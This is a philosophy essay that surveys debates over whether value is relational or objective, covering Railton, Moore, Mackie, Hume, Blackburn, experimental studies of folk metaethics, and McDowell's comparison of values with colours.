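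Fix objects to Niebuhr's view that needs come first, because to say what an animal needs is already to say what is good for it. Needs can also be explained by capacities. Sharks need water and people need air because they extract oxygen in different ways. It is therefore better to end the explanation with capacities, since a capacity is not itself good or bad for its owner.

This account fits the poisoned terrier well, since a seizure is a failure of several capacities at once. It also fits the ascetic's kidneys. But Fix takes the standards from the kind of animal and understands individuals in relation to their kind, which is a problem when individuals differ. Some rabbits lack the enzyme that breaks down atropine, one of belladonna's main poisons, and they aren't protected by the fact that other rabbits have it. Ben's allergy to asparagus raises the same problem. Fix could say that belladonna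 hinders this rabbit's digestion and asparagus hinders this man's breathing. That seems right, but then s in V(x, s) is an individual, and the kind supplies only the standard of healthy functioning.

Richards (2005), in *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Logical Structure of Valuation*, relies on fitness, biology's own measure of success, rather than on characteristic capacities. He analyses value as a four-place relation in which something is good with respect to a way of functioning, for an organism, in an environment. A giraffe's long neck is bad for its circulation but good for browsing, though only where there are tall trees. Feathers help penguins keep warm but would do nothing for a tapeworm. Such claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks.

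Richards complains that Railton leaves out the environment. That is unfair to the 1986 account, in which A's circumstances partly determine A's interests. Still, it is useful to specify both the respect and the environment in which something is good for someone, because many disputes disappear once we do. Fitness is a less convincing foundation. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. Evolution has fitted them to spawn, yet it would be odd to say that the exhaustion and decay that follow are good for them. What spreads an animal's genes is therefore different from what benefits the animal, although the two usually coincide.

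Desire-based accounts have one clear advantage over all of these. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* starts from a passage in another of Railton's papers, where Railton says that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive". He thinks it would be "intolerably alienated" to imagine that someone's good could leave them entirely cold. Suppose Ana has an exceptional gift for music, has tried it for years and understands it thoroughly, but finds it dreary. On a capacity account, practising is good for her in at least one way, while on Railton's it may not be good for her at all. Fix can add that music might hinder Ana's other capacities and so be bad for her overall, but then her boredom matters only if it gets in the way of something else.

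I suspect that neither account covers everything we mean by benefit. The account based on capacities explains health and injury better, and it applies easily to animals that could never consider what they would want if they knew more. The account based on informed desires works better for careers and friendships, where it matters whether the person can care about them.

### Can a good be mine?

The English philosopher G. E. Moore thought that the idea of a good relative to a person was confused. He was attacking egoism, the view that each person's own happiness is the only thing he ought to pursue. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks what "my own good" could mean. He argues that a thing can belong to me, and so can my possession of it, but its goodness "can in no possible sense be private". So when I call something my own good, I must mean that it is good absolutely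 that I should have it.

He concludes that if it is good absolutely that I have something, everyone else has as much reason as I do to aim at my having it. He also concludes that egoism contradicts itself, because it makes each person's happiness the only good thing there is, which cannot be true of more than one person's happiness.

Rosati (2007) replies that Moore has misread the grammar. Moore treats "The water is good for Lonnie" as a complete claim, that the water is good, with "for Lonnie" attached. In the notation used here, he reads V(x, s) as V(x) plus a label identifying whose x is. But "good for" can express a single relation that does not contain absolute goodness. Rosati points out that "The Corolla is a good car" similarly doesn't combine the claim that the Corolla is good with the claim that it is a car.

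The mistake is easier to see with poison. By Moore's reasoning, nothing could be poisonous *to dogs*, because only the chocolate, not its poisonousness, can belong to a dog. We would have to say that it is poisonous absolutely for chocolate to be inside a dog, which hardly means anything. Once we treat goodness as a relation between a thing and a subject, the contradiction in egoism also disappears. "Ana's happiness is the only thing good for Ana" and "Ben's happiness is the only thing good for Ben" can both be true. Egoism may still be a bad theory, but this argument does not refute it.

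Another of Moore's tests is to imagine a thing existing entirely alone and ask whether it would still be good. People often answer that it would, which seems to show that goodness is not a relation to anything else. Fix applies the test to a universe that contains only a cabbage. We can say the cabbage is not edible, because nobody is there to eat it, or that it is, because people and rabbits could eat that sort of thing. Even on the second answer, edibility is a relation to possible eaters. Likewise, we may call a solitary cave good because we are thinking of animals that could shelter in it.

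These replies show that "good for" makes sense without absolute goodness, but not that nothing is good absolutely. Richard Kraut defends that further claim in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2012), where he argues that absolute goodness gives us no reasons of its own. If smoking is bad for Ana, she has a reason to stop, and learning that her smoking is also bad absolutely seems to give her no further reason. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, similarly holds that everything good must be good for someone, and that this explains why it is good. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, treats the question as open and allows that both kinds of value may exist.

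Donald Regan, a follower of Moore whose argument Rosati discusses, offers a better version of Moore's objection by asking what "for" adds. If what is good for Ana depends on what satisfies her, then a life of trivial pursuits could be as good for her as Bach's was for Bach, and would have an equal claim on other people's help. Regan finds that implausible. If it depends instead on real excellence, then "for Ana" seems to tell us only whose life the excellence occurs in. Rosati's example of a permanently comatose patient counts against reducing "for" to a location. If someone hangs a Picasso in the patient's hospital room, the room contains something excellent, but the patient's life goes no better. Whether something benefits a person depends on how it suits that person, which its excellence and location don't determine.

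Regan's worry about trivial pursuits instead concerns what other people have reason to do. Thomas Hurka, in *Against ‘Good For’* (2021), takes a similar line. He accepts the use of "good for" merely to describe something, for instance to say that it fulfils a person's desire. He objects only to the idea that the phrase picks out a distinctive kind of value. If Hurka is right, Railton could be correct about every fact concerning Lonnie and still not have described a value.

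### Mackie's sense of "objective value"

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who held that in making moral judgements we claim an objectivity that nothing has, saw this difficulty in the 1970s. In a sentence that Fyfe quotes in *Are there objective values?*, Mackie grants that we may call a thing good simply because it satisfies a desire, and that whether it does so is an objective matter. But he says this objectivity "does not constitute in our sense an objective value".

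Mackie's sense of "objective" was much more demanding. *Inventing Right and Wrong* describes a tradition on which knowing an objective value is enough both to show people what to do and to ensure that they do it, whatever their other inclinations. Plato would trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power because he thought that acquaintance with the Form of the Good would be enough to make them pursue it. Knowing that clear fluids would help Lonnie does not have this effect. It gives him a reason to drink them, but only because he wants to feel better. *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory* explains that Mackie saw nothing strange in a reason made up of a desire and a causal connection. Such a reason may lapse when the desire does. And a passer-by who doesn't care about Lonnie can know all the facts about his dehydration and have no reason of this kind to fetch him a drink.

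Railton replies by rejecting the standard. He borrows David Hume's character of the sensible knave, who breaks his word and steals whenever doing so benefits him. The knave can agree that he is acting unjustly and ask "But what is that to me?" without misunderstanding what injustice is. He doesn't doubt that justice exists, any more than someone indifferent to money doubts that there are rich people. So, for Railton, a fact can be about value even if some rational people have no reason to act on it. He compares the "ought" in "the rafters ought to have been thicker", which we can translate as a claim about what a roof needs to bear a given amount of snow. He also admits that he has established little at this stage, since his account of a person's good is one that "perfect moral skeptics can admit".

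Fyfe thinks much of the dispute is only about the word "objective". He once defended the same position in two online debates at the same time, arguing in one that there are objective moral values and in the other that there are not, because the question meant different things in the two debates. In the minimal sense of "objective" used here, Railton is right and Lonnie's good is objective. But, as Mackie noticed, people who ask whether cruelty is objectively bad usually want to know whether everybody has a reason not to be cruel. A definition doesn't settle that. Nor does the fact that cruelty is bad for its victims settle it by itself, since a poisoner can use the same table of theobromine doses as a vet.

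Fix argues briefly that "good for" is normative anyway. Philosophers usually find normative properties puzzling because physics can be done without mentioning them, they seem to cause nothing, and we might explain our experience without them. Fix says that being good for an animal raises the same puzzles, so if these puzzles are a guide to which properties are normative, being good for an animal is one of them. This doesn't seem enough to me. Physics can also be done without mentioning offside or legal tender. And Mackie's point was about authority, which a property doesn't gain by raising these puzzles.

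If Mackie is right about what objective value requires, then the relational view has to add a connection between what is good for someone and what people have reason to do. Rosati proposes the most ambitious one. She holds that if something is good for Ana, everyone has a reason to promote it, or at least not to deprive her of it. This need not be the strongest reason anyone has. Ana's parents may have special duties to her, strangers are often badly placed to help, and an adult's good consists partly in running her own life. Kraut asks Rosati whether, since disease is bad for the trees in a forest, we all have a reason to keep every tree healthy. She answers that trees have no welfare, and that "good for" means something else when we say it of them. What is good for people gives us reasons, on her view, because people themselves have value.

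Rosati's answer brings back the value of the subject, which Fix had argued is unnecessary. The two views are compatible, however, because they answer different questions. Ana's nature may settle what is good for her, while her value explains why Ben should care. But if her value is a source of demands on everyone, whatever they want, it is the kind of thing Mackie denied exists. Rosati would then need to defend it separately, because the facts about what benefits Ana would not establish it.

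Korsgaard looks for the connection in the agent. She holds that things are good only by being good for some person or animal, but that this relation has no normative force for us until we ask, as creatures who must act, which ends are worth pursuing. She does not think we should promote every such good. Calm nerves and accurate shooting would benefit a would-be assassin, but we need not help him acquire either. Her account explains why the same relation can guide one person and leave another unmoved, without treating commands as properties of trees or dogs. It also makes that force depend on the standpoint of those who have to decide what to do. Mackie would probably not have called that objective, though he could have agreed with her that chocolate harms dogs.

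## What do projectivists think happens when we find value in things?

Mackie denied that anything has the authority people find in moral values, so he had to explain why moral values seem to have it. His explanation was a form of projectivism, the view that we experience our own attitudes as if they were features of the things that arouse them. Projectivism is also one of the four accounts of the dish of asparagus that Ana and Ben shared.

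### Hume's gilding

Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment* (1751), distinguishes reason from taste, by which he means the capacity for both moral and aesthetic feeling. Reason discovers objects as they are, while taste adds something to them, "gilding or staining all natural objects with the colours, borrowed from internal sentiment". On this view, value seems to belong to the object, as a gilded frame seems to be made of gold, but we have added it.

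Hume argues for this by elimination, taking ingratitude as his example. Someone has been kind to you and you repay him with ill will. Reason can discover only matters of fact and relations, so the crime would have to be one or the other. The relevant fact is your state of mind, ill will or indifference, and neither is always a crime. If the crime is instead a relation, it would be the contrast between his conduct and yours, but the same contrast exists when someone treats you badly and you respond with kindness, which is admirable. If we say that the crime is breaking a moral rule, Hume asks how we discover the rule. Apparently we discover it by examining the moral relations of actions, which is where we started.

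He thinks the same is true of beauty. Euclid described all the properties of the circle but never mentioned its beauty, because its beauty is only the effect the figure has on a certain kind of mind. Similarly, a pillar has dimensions and proportions but no elegance until someone looks at it.

Hume's most famous example is a young tree that outgrows its parent and kills it. He says the tree stands in the same relations to its parent as Nero did to his mother Agrippina when he murdered her, yet nobody blames the tree. The comparison is weak, because Nero knew what he was doing. Hume himself appeals to the killer's knowledge elsewhere in the essay, when he contrasts Nero with Oedipus, who didn't know that the man he killed was his father. Someone who thinks wrongness is a relation could include the killer's knowledge and intentions in it.

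A better argument rests on a difference between mathematical and moral judgment. A mathematician infers unknown relations in a triangle from known ones. In a moral case, we have to know all the relevant facts, such as who attacked whom and why, before we can judge at all. Reason then has nothing left to discover, and according to Hume, we add a feeling.

None of this counts against every relational account of value. The relations that Hume considers hold between the parts of an action, or between a killer and a victim. He does not consider benefit or harm, and the young tree's growth is bad for its parent whether or not anyone is watching. His own account of beauty makes it depend on a relation between a figure and a mind. He also defines virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and says that it is a plain matter of fact which actions do this. If we take that definition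 literally, virtue is a relation between an action and a human spectator. The metaphor of gilding also implies that we mistake this feeling for part of the object.

### Three claims about the asparagus

No projectivist believes that disgust leaves Ben's head and coats the asparagus. Without the metaphor, projectivism combines up to three claims:

- **Appearance:** the disgustingness seems to Ben to be in the dish.
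- **Cause:** it seems that way because he feels disgust, and not because he has perceived a disgusting quality.
- **Absence:** the dish has no quality that answers to the way it seems.

In a moral example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism*, Jane sees two youths hurting a cat. She hears the cat howl, infers that it is in pain, and feels disapproval, which leads her to judge that the act is impermissible. She takes the impermissibility to be out there in the world, though she doesn't see it the way she sees the cat's brown fur.

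In *Is Moral Projectivism Empirically Tractable?*, Joyce calls a view "minimal projectivism" if it holds that value appears to us to be in things and that our emotions or attitudes cause this appearance. Such a view doesn't imply that the value isn't there. If fear makes a frozen lake seem dangerous to Ana, the ice may still be thin. In the same way, Ben's disgust could make the dish seem bad to him even if it really is bad.

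How something seems can also differ from what a person believes. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows that it is straight. Joyce imagines a person who has been convinced by therapy that house spiders are harmless, but who still can't help finding the one in the bathtub threatening. Likewise, Ben may sincerely say that his dislike of asparagus is only a matter of taste, while the asparagus still seems revolting in itself.

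### Mackie's two arguments

Mackie called projection "objectification". *Patterns of objectification* quotes his description of it as our "tendency to read our feelings into their objects". He thought this tendency explains why people believe in objective values, and he had two main arguments that the belief is false.

The argument from relativity starts from the variation in moral codes between societies. Mackie agreed that disagreement alone proves little. But he thought that scientists disagree mostly because their evidence is incomplete, whereas people's moral views seem to follow from how they already live. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, more than the other way round. Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity* quotes him as saying that the variation is easier to explain if moral codes "reflect ways of life" than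 if they express perceptions, most of them badly distorted, of objective values.

One reply to Mackie is that people everywhere accept the same general principles, which lead to different rules in different circumstances. Mackie thought this reply only partly successful, because people often condemn an act at once, without deriving the verdict from any principle. His argument is weaker still against relational values. If what is good for people depends on their circumstances, we should expect their moral codes to vary with their ways of life. For example, a strict rule about sharing wells may be good for people in a desert but pointless for people beside a lake.

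The argument from queerness is that objective values would be unlike anything else we know of. *The Argument from Queerness* points out that it is really a set of arguments, each of which concerns a feature that objective values would supposedly need and that has no place in a scientific view of the world. Such values would have to guide anyone who knew about them, whatever that person wanted. We would need a special faculty to detect them. They would also need some connection with ordinary features of the world. We say that an act is wrong because it is cruel, but Mackie asks what this "because" could stand for. It is simpler, he thinks, to suppose that the cruelty causes us to condemn the act, and that we then mistake our condemnation for the discovery of a further quality. (John McDowell replies that values might be no stranger than colours.)

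Mackie called his view an error theory. On the usual interpretation, the argument runs:

1. When we call an act wrong, part of what we mean is that it has a quality that objectively demands that we not do it.
2. Nothing has such a quality.
3. So no act is wrong.

In *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, Berker (2019) argues that Mackie never drew this conclusion. By Berker's count, Mackie says 46 times that there are no objective values and 14 times that there are no objective moral values, but never that there are no moral values. Later in the same book, Mackie defends a moral theory of his own. Gilbert Harman joked that this was like proving that God does not exist and then asking whether He is wise and loving. On Berker's reading, Mackie's thesis and his moral theory are consistent, because Mackie thought that right and wrong exist but depend on human concerns, and that the only error is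 to suppose they are independent of those concerns. Berker admits that this reading makes it somewhat puzzling that Mackie also called himself a moral sceptic.

The difference matters because Mackie accepted that some evaluations are true. Judges at a sheepdog trial can be right or wrong about which dog did best by the standards of the competition. If Berker is right, Mackie could say something similar about morality, as long as nobody claims that moral standards bind people whose concerns don't support them.

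### How Blackburn keeps moral truth

Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, accepts Hume's picture but sees no error in the way people ordinarily talk. In *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy* (2002), he sums up his disagreement with Mackie: "The talk is okay, it is the philosopher who is wrong."

Blackburn starts from expressivism, the view that moral sentences express attitudes rather than report them. "Ouch!" expresses pain, while "I am in pain" reports it, and only the report can be false. A. J. Ayer, an earlier expressivist, thought that saying "Stealing money is wrong" was like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. A subjectivist would instead take the sentence to report that the speaker, or the speaker's society, disapproves of stealing.

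However, moral sentences don't behave much like exclamations. Someone who has no objection to stealing can say "If stealing is wrong, then so is borrowing without permission." In that sentence, the words "stealing is wrong" express no disapproval. Yet they have to mean the same there as they do alone, or we could not combine that sentence with "Stealing is wrong" to conclude that borrowing without permission is wrong.

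Quasi-realism is the project of explaining how people who are only expressing attitudes can be entitled to talk like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two approaches, which Blackburn calls the slow track and the fast track. The slow track explains one kind of sentence at a time. For example, the sentence about borrowing might express disapproval of anyone who condemns stealing but tolerates borrowing without permission. The fast track starts with the word "true". If calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it, then anyone who can properly say "Stealing is wrong" can also say "It is true that stealing is wrong", and perhaps use the rest of the realist's vocabulary too.

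Expressivists have the most trouble with sentences such as "Cruelty would be wrong even if we liked it", which seem to mean that wrongness doesn't depend on us. Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, explains how Blackburn handles them. Blackburn takes "Cruelty is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean that if we didn't disapprove of cruelty, it wouldn't be wrong. He treats this as a moral opinion, and accepting it would roughly mean being willing to excuse cruelty wherever people had come to enjoy it. Blackburn finds that attitude repugnant, so he rejects the opinion and affirms its opposite, which is also a moral commitment.

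This explains why we judge cruelty differently from asparagus. Ben would hardly say that asparagus would still be disgusting if he liked it, and he might be glad if he came to like it. But if he came to enjoy cruelty, we would now say that he had become a worse person. A quasi-realist can explain this contrast by how we feel about changes in our own attitudes, without supposing that cruelty has a kind of property that asparagus lacks.

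Berker objects to the beginning of Blackburn's account. Suppose that an act is obligatory if and only if it produces the most happiness. Then if an act were not obligatory, it would not produce the most happiness. But being obligatory is not why an act produces the most happiness. The "if" holds in both directions while the dependence runs in only one, so Blackburn has not yet explained what it means to say, or to deny, that wrongness depends on our attitudes. Berker suggests that quasi-realists start instead from the "because" in "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar", which states the basis of an attitude, although he finds a problem with this proposal too.

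More often, critics accept that Blackburn can deny, as a moral claim, that values depend on our attitudes, but say that his theory still implies it because it explains moral judgements only by attitudes. Others worry that if quasi-realism lets Blackburn say it is a mind-independent fact that stealing is wrong, it isn't obvious what he still disagrees with realists about. One answer is that they explain our judgements differently. A realist can say that slavery's wrongness helped lead people to condemn it, whereas Blackburn's explanation needs only slavery's ordinary features and people's responses to them. Either way, a person can sincerely say that a value is mind-independent without being committed to realism.

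### Report, projection or relation?

These views differ on what Ben is doing when he says "The asparagus is disgusting". Mackie's and Blackburn's theories are mainly about morality, but applying them to food makes the contrast clearer.

| View | What Ben is doing | Is what he says true? |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism | Reporting that the dish disgusts him | Yes, if it does |
| Error theory | Ascribing to the dish a quality that it lacks | No |
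| Quasi-realism | Expressing his disgust | He can call it true, and Ana can deny it |
| Relational view | Saying that the dish is disgusting to him, with "to him" left out | Yes, if the dish stands in that relation to him |

Subjectivism and the relational view are nearly the same for taste, because the relation depends largely on how Ben responds. They differ when the value is a benefit or a harm, because a description of Ben's feelings would not include his allergy.

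Projectivism is harder to separate from the relational view, because both can be true of the same case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could accept the whole story about Jane and the cat and still identify impermissibility with something real, such as an act's power to arouse a certain response. Similarly, the asparagus contains compounds that revolt people with a palate like Ben's. His disgust may be what makes the dish seem disgusting in itself. Projectivists would then be right that the dish lacks the one-place quality of being disgusting, but it still has the two-place quality of being disgusting to Ben.

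People can also overlook the second place in a relation without projecting. Before Einstein, people didn't realize that simultaneity is relative to a frame of reference, but they weren't projecting a feeling onto it. To show that Ben is projecting, we would have to show that his disgust explains how the dish seems to him.

### Does emotion cause the appearance of value?

The appearance and cause claims are about human psychology, so Joyce argues that we have to test them like any other empirical claims. Studying Ben's mind couldn't test the absence claim, because it couldn't show what the asparagus lacks.

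Any test first requires a definition of "objective." Pölzler (2015), in *Further Problems with Projectivism*, explains that Joyce uses the word to mean independent of the mental states of the subject who has the experience. Objectivity in this sense is relative to a person. Sally's sadness depends on her own mind, so it is not objective for her, but for anyone else it is an objective fact that they can discover.

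Joyce thinks that the evidence on what causes moral judgements, together with the evidence on how morality seems to us, comes close to establishing projectivism. Pölzler disagrees, mainly about the causes. Supporters often cite two studies that Simone Schnall and colleagues published in 2008. In one, the experimenters disgusted some participants, for instance with a foul smell in the room, and then had them judge how wrong various actions were. Disgust made judgements harsher regardless of people's awareness of their bodies in only one of the study's four experiments. The difference in that experiment averaged 0.6 points on a seven-point scale and was significant for only two of the four stories with a weak smell and one of the four with a strong smell.

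The other study tested the effect of cleanliness by having some participants wash their hands after watching a film clip of a filthy toilet. Those who washed rated the wrongness of the actions at 4.73 out of 7 on average, and those who did not rated it at 5.43. The difference was significant for two of the six actions. Pölzler adds that disgust may have made people notice more of what was bad about the actions, or infer that something must be wrong, and that neither would be projection. Brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues in 2001 also showed little activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered dilemmas about impersonal harm.

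These studies count against the idea that we need to feel something each time we make a moral judgement, but less against a projectivist who thinks that emotions shape our attitudes over many years. A person who learned as a child to be horrified by theft may condemn it calmly at forty. But this version of projectivism is much harder to test, because researchers can learn little about what someone felt at the age of five by exposing them to a smell in a laboratory.

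Pölzler also points out that what causes a moral judgement may differ from what makes it seem objective. If one attitude caused both, people should be more inclined to treat a moral claim as objective the more strongly they agree with it. One early study found this correlation, but two others did not.

### Do people treat values as objective?

In that early study, *The psychology of meta-ethics*, the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenters then chose five statements on which the student had fairly strong views, two of them ethical, and told the student that somebody else disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was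 surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was, or that the student might be the one who was mistaken.

The experimenters calculated a score from 1 (least objective) to 3 (most objective) from the two sets of answers. A student who called a statement true and the other person mistaken scored 3. A student who called it an opinion and thought that neither person had to be mistaken scored 1, and mixed answers scored 2. In a second experiment, with 76 participants, they replaced the question about truth and opinion with one about whether there could be a correct answer.

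| Type of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

On average, the participants treated ethics almost as they treated science, but their responses varied widely between issues. In the first experiment, 61 per cent called it true that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is morally bad, but only 36 per cent called it true that donating anonymously is morally good. For statements about abortion and stem cell research, the figure was 2 per cent. Only 13 of the 50 students put all eight ethical statements they rated in the same category. The scores in the table probably exaggerate how objective ethics seems in general, because they come only from statements that the participants felt strongly about.

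Goodwin and Darley found more objectivist answers among people who based their ethics on a divine being, and among those who thought that every good person shares their moral beliefs. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes other research in which people who were more open to new experiences gave more relativist answers. According to Beebe, a later study by Goodwin and Darley found that people treat a moral claim as more objective when they think that most others agree with it. They also treat condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise of good deeds. This last result might suit projectivism if people feel more strongly about wrongdoing. The result about agreement seems to fit less well, because a belief about how many others agree is not a feeling about the act.

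What the participants meant by their answers is less clear. In the second experiment, 83 per cent said that there could be a correct answer about the wrongness of robbing a bank, and the same percentage said so about a statement on driving on the left side of the road. Presumably they knew that people had decided which side to drive on. They may have meant only that a rule exists and that anyone who denies it is wrong, which is judgement-independence at most.

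The question about disagreement also doesn't account for relational values. Someone who thinks asparagus is good for Ana and bad for Ben will say that neither is mistaken, although both state facts. People who called a statement true but said that neither side need be mistaken got a middling score on the scale. For ethical statements, 11 of 100 responses in the first experiment and 12 of 152 in the second took this form. Goodwin and Darley take these responses to be consistent with subjectivism, but they are just as consistent with the view that the truth is relative to something other than a state of mind. Joyce objects instead that such studies measure what people believe about morality, not how they experience it.

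In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) tested whether people's judgments about a moral disagreement depend on who disagrees. Participants read, for example, about a man who stabs a passer-by to test his new knife. They then imagined that a classmate thought the stabbing wrong and that someone else thought it permissible. The other person was a fellow student, a member of an isolated warrior society or an extraterrestrial whose species cared only about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that at least one of the two must be mistaken fell from above 5 for the fellow student to about 3 for the extraterrestrial. The researchers concluded that people are relativists, but that this rarely shows because they usually think about disagreements within their own culture.

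Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) later cast doubt on that conclusion in *Folk moral objectivism*. They reproduced the original pattern but suspected that participants thought the extraterrestrial had misunderstood what a stabbing does to a person. When the researchers changed the stories to rule this out, most participants gave objectivist answers again. They concluded that people are objectivists about harmful acts they regard as unjust, not necessarily about all of morality. This conclusion also fits Goodwin and Darley's contrast between robbery and abortion.

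Other researchers tried to improve the questions. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright (2020) explained the competing views to their participants, checked that they had understood them and let them choose among realism and several kinds of anti-realism. Most of the answers were anti-realist, and individuals often gave different kinds of answers about different issues. The explanations may have changed people's opinions, but without them many would have answered a different question, such as whether they were sure or whether an act was wrong in all circumstances. Sarkissian, in *Aspects of Folk Morality*, describes people's views as "woolier" than most philosophers had assumed. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, compare Goodwin and Darley's approach with a rival one, since people's apparent objectivism depends partly on how researchers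 measure it.

The results for beauty are clearer. Florian Cova and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, surveyed more than 2,000 people in 19 countries. Participants thought of something they found beautiful, imagined that someone else disagreed, and said whether one of them was right and the other wrong. The proportions varied by country, but most people did not think that one side had to be wrong. Most participants did not claim more for a judgement of beauty than for a preference in food, although philosophers since Hume and Kant have tended to assume that people do.

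This makes it harder to argue that beauty must seem objective to people because they believe it is objective. It does not refute Hume's account of the circle, because a thing can seem beautiful in itself to someone who, when asked, says that beauty is a matter of taste.

### What the experiments mean for Mackie

Mackie's error theory depends on the premise that people claim objectivity when they make moral judgments. Without it, people could be right that cruelty is wrong even if nothing is objectively wrong, because they would not be claiming that cruelty is objectively wrong. Mackie also accepted that his theory conflicts with common sense and therefore "needs very solid support" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

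On present evidence, the premise is plausible for robbery and unprovoked stabbing, doubtful for abortion and euthanasia, and probably false for beauty. Mackie expected people to give up the objectivity of aesthetic values more readily than that of moral ones. But the variation between moral issues is a problem for him, since he thought the claim to objectivity was part of the meaning of moral words, and "wrong" presumably means the same whether we apply it to robbery or to abortion.

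He could reply that people are poor judges of what their own words commit them to. Socrates' companions used the word "justice" confidently but could not define it. A person might tell an experimenter that abortion is a matter of opinion and then argue about it that evening as though there were a fact to get right. If so, researchers would learn more from how people argue and what they treat as a reason to change their minds than from the labels they choose in a survey. And even if people do claim objectivity, Mackie needs them to claim that some demand binds everyone, whatever each person wants. That is a much stronger commitment than thinking that someone who disagrees about robbery is mistaken, and none of these questionnaires asked about it.

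If fewer people were objectivists, that would help some of Mackie's opponents and hurt others. Many realists argue that because morality seems objective, we should believe it is unless we find a good reason not to. If it does not seem objective to most people, that argument loses its first premise. Blackburn would have less realist-sounding talk to explain. A relational view of value would clash less with common sense, although an answer such as "neither of them is mistaken" does not show what people think the value is relative to.

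The surveys can't show whether values are objective, because a widely shared belief can be false. In 1900, for example, almost everyone surveyed about simultaneity would have agreed on the wrong answer. Pölzler thinks empirical research could still contribute to the dispute in principle, for instance by testing the psychological premises of arguments like Mackie's.

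## Do things have value in the way they have colour?

Hume wrote that taste stains objects with borrowed colours, drawing on a theory of colour that many philosophers of his time accepted. On that theory, a tomato reflects some kinds of light into our eyes, and the redness we see is a sensation that we mistake for a feature of the tomato. If colour is a projection and value is like colour, value is a projection too. In the 1980s some philosophers kept Hume's comparison but argued that tomatoes really are red, and that things can be valuable in much the same way.

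Their argument relies on a distinction that John Locke made famous in the seventeenth century, between primary qualities, such as shape and size, and secondary qualities, such as colour, taste and smell. Rockwood (2021) argues in *Secondary Qualities as Dispositions* that Locke took secondary qualities to be dispositions to produce sensations in us. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break if dropped, and it is fragile even while it stands on a shelf. Similarly, a tomato in a closed refrigerator is red because it would look red to us if we took it out.

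A square table also tends to look square, but we can say what squareness is (four equal straight sides and four right angles) without mentioning how anything looks. On the dispositional account, we can't do this for redness. Some philosophers disagree and identify redness with a way of reflecting light. Patkowski (2014), in *Does McDowell's Sensibility Theory Lead to an Unacceptable Relativism?*, objects that if physicists found that red cherries had the surface structure they had associated with green things, we would still call the cherries red.

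### Two senses of "subjective"

In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), John McDowell agrees with Mackie that we experience value as a feature of things. When Ana finds an act cruel, for example, she seems to be noticing something about the act. McDowell also agrees that it is hard to believe in the kind of value that Mackie's argument from queerness attacks. But he thinks Mackie was wrong to assume that a real value would have to be independent of how people respond to it, as shape is.

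McDowell distinguishes two senses in which a quality may be called subjective. In the first, we cannot understand what the quality is without mentioning experiences. In the second, the quality is a figment, so an experience of it is not an experience of anything. Colours are subjective in the first sense, but it does not follow that they are subjective in the second. McDowell says that colours are "there independently of any particular apparent experience of them" (quoted in López de Sa 2006, *The Case against Evaluative Realism*). Someone can mistake a white shirt for a pink one under a red lamp, and a tomato that ripened after the last human being had died would still be the kind of thing that looks red to creatures like us.

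If values are like colours, their connection with our attitudes is no longer strange. It is no mystery that red things look red to us, since looking red to us is part of what being red is. It would be a mystery, by contrast, if squareness had a built-in power to attract us.

Values of this kind would be judgement-independent. Whether they would be mind-independent is harder to say. No one's mental state makes the tomato in the refrigerator red, but we can't explain its redness without mentioning the mental states people would have if they saw it. McDowell's argument shows only that values *could* be real in this way. Patkowski thinks McDowell meant the comparison to establish only that possibility, and that his case for the reality of particular values rests on the habits of response that people share.

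### Made for each other

The British philosopher David Wiggins developed a similar view in his essay "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987). He considers pairs of a property and a response that are, in his phrase, made for each other, such as the funny and amusement, or the shameful and shame. Neither member of a pair can be explained without the other. We can't say what is funny without mentioning amusement, and we can't say what amusement is, as opposed to laughter from tickling or nerves, without mentioning that people are amused at things they find funny.

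He suggests how such a pair could develop. People start by laughing at roughly the same things. They then compare jokes, pointing out what one has and another lacks, and teach one another to notice wit or timing. As their amusement becomes more discriminating, they can pick out finer differences in what is funny, and this trains their amusement further. Eventually, a person can laugh at something and later agree that it wasn't funny.

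According to *Value judgements* (2004), McDowell likens the relation between values and our responses to that between siblings, rather than parent and child. On a projectivist view, our feelings are the parent of the apparent value, whereas on the view that Mackie attacked, the value is the parent of our feelings. McDowell and Wiggins think that we have to explain values and feelings in terms of each other.

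### Causing a response and meriting it

McDowell accepts that the comparison with colour is imperfect. A tomato is red because of the experience it tends to cause, but he thinks a virtue also merits the approval it causes, meaning that it makes approval appropriate. House spiders, for example, frighten many people without meriting fear, while radon, an invisible radioactive gas that seeps into cellars and can cause lung cancer, merits fear but frightens hardly anyone.

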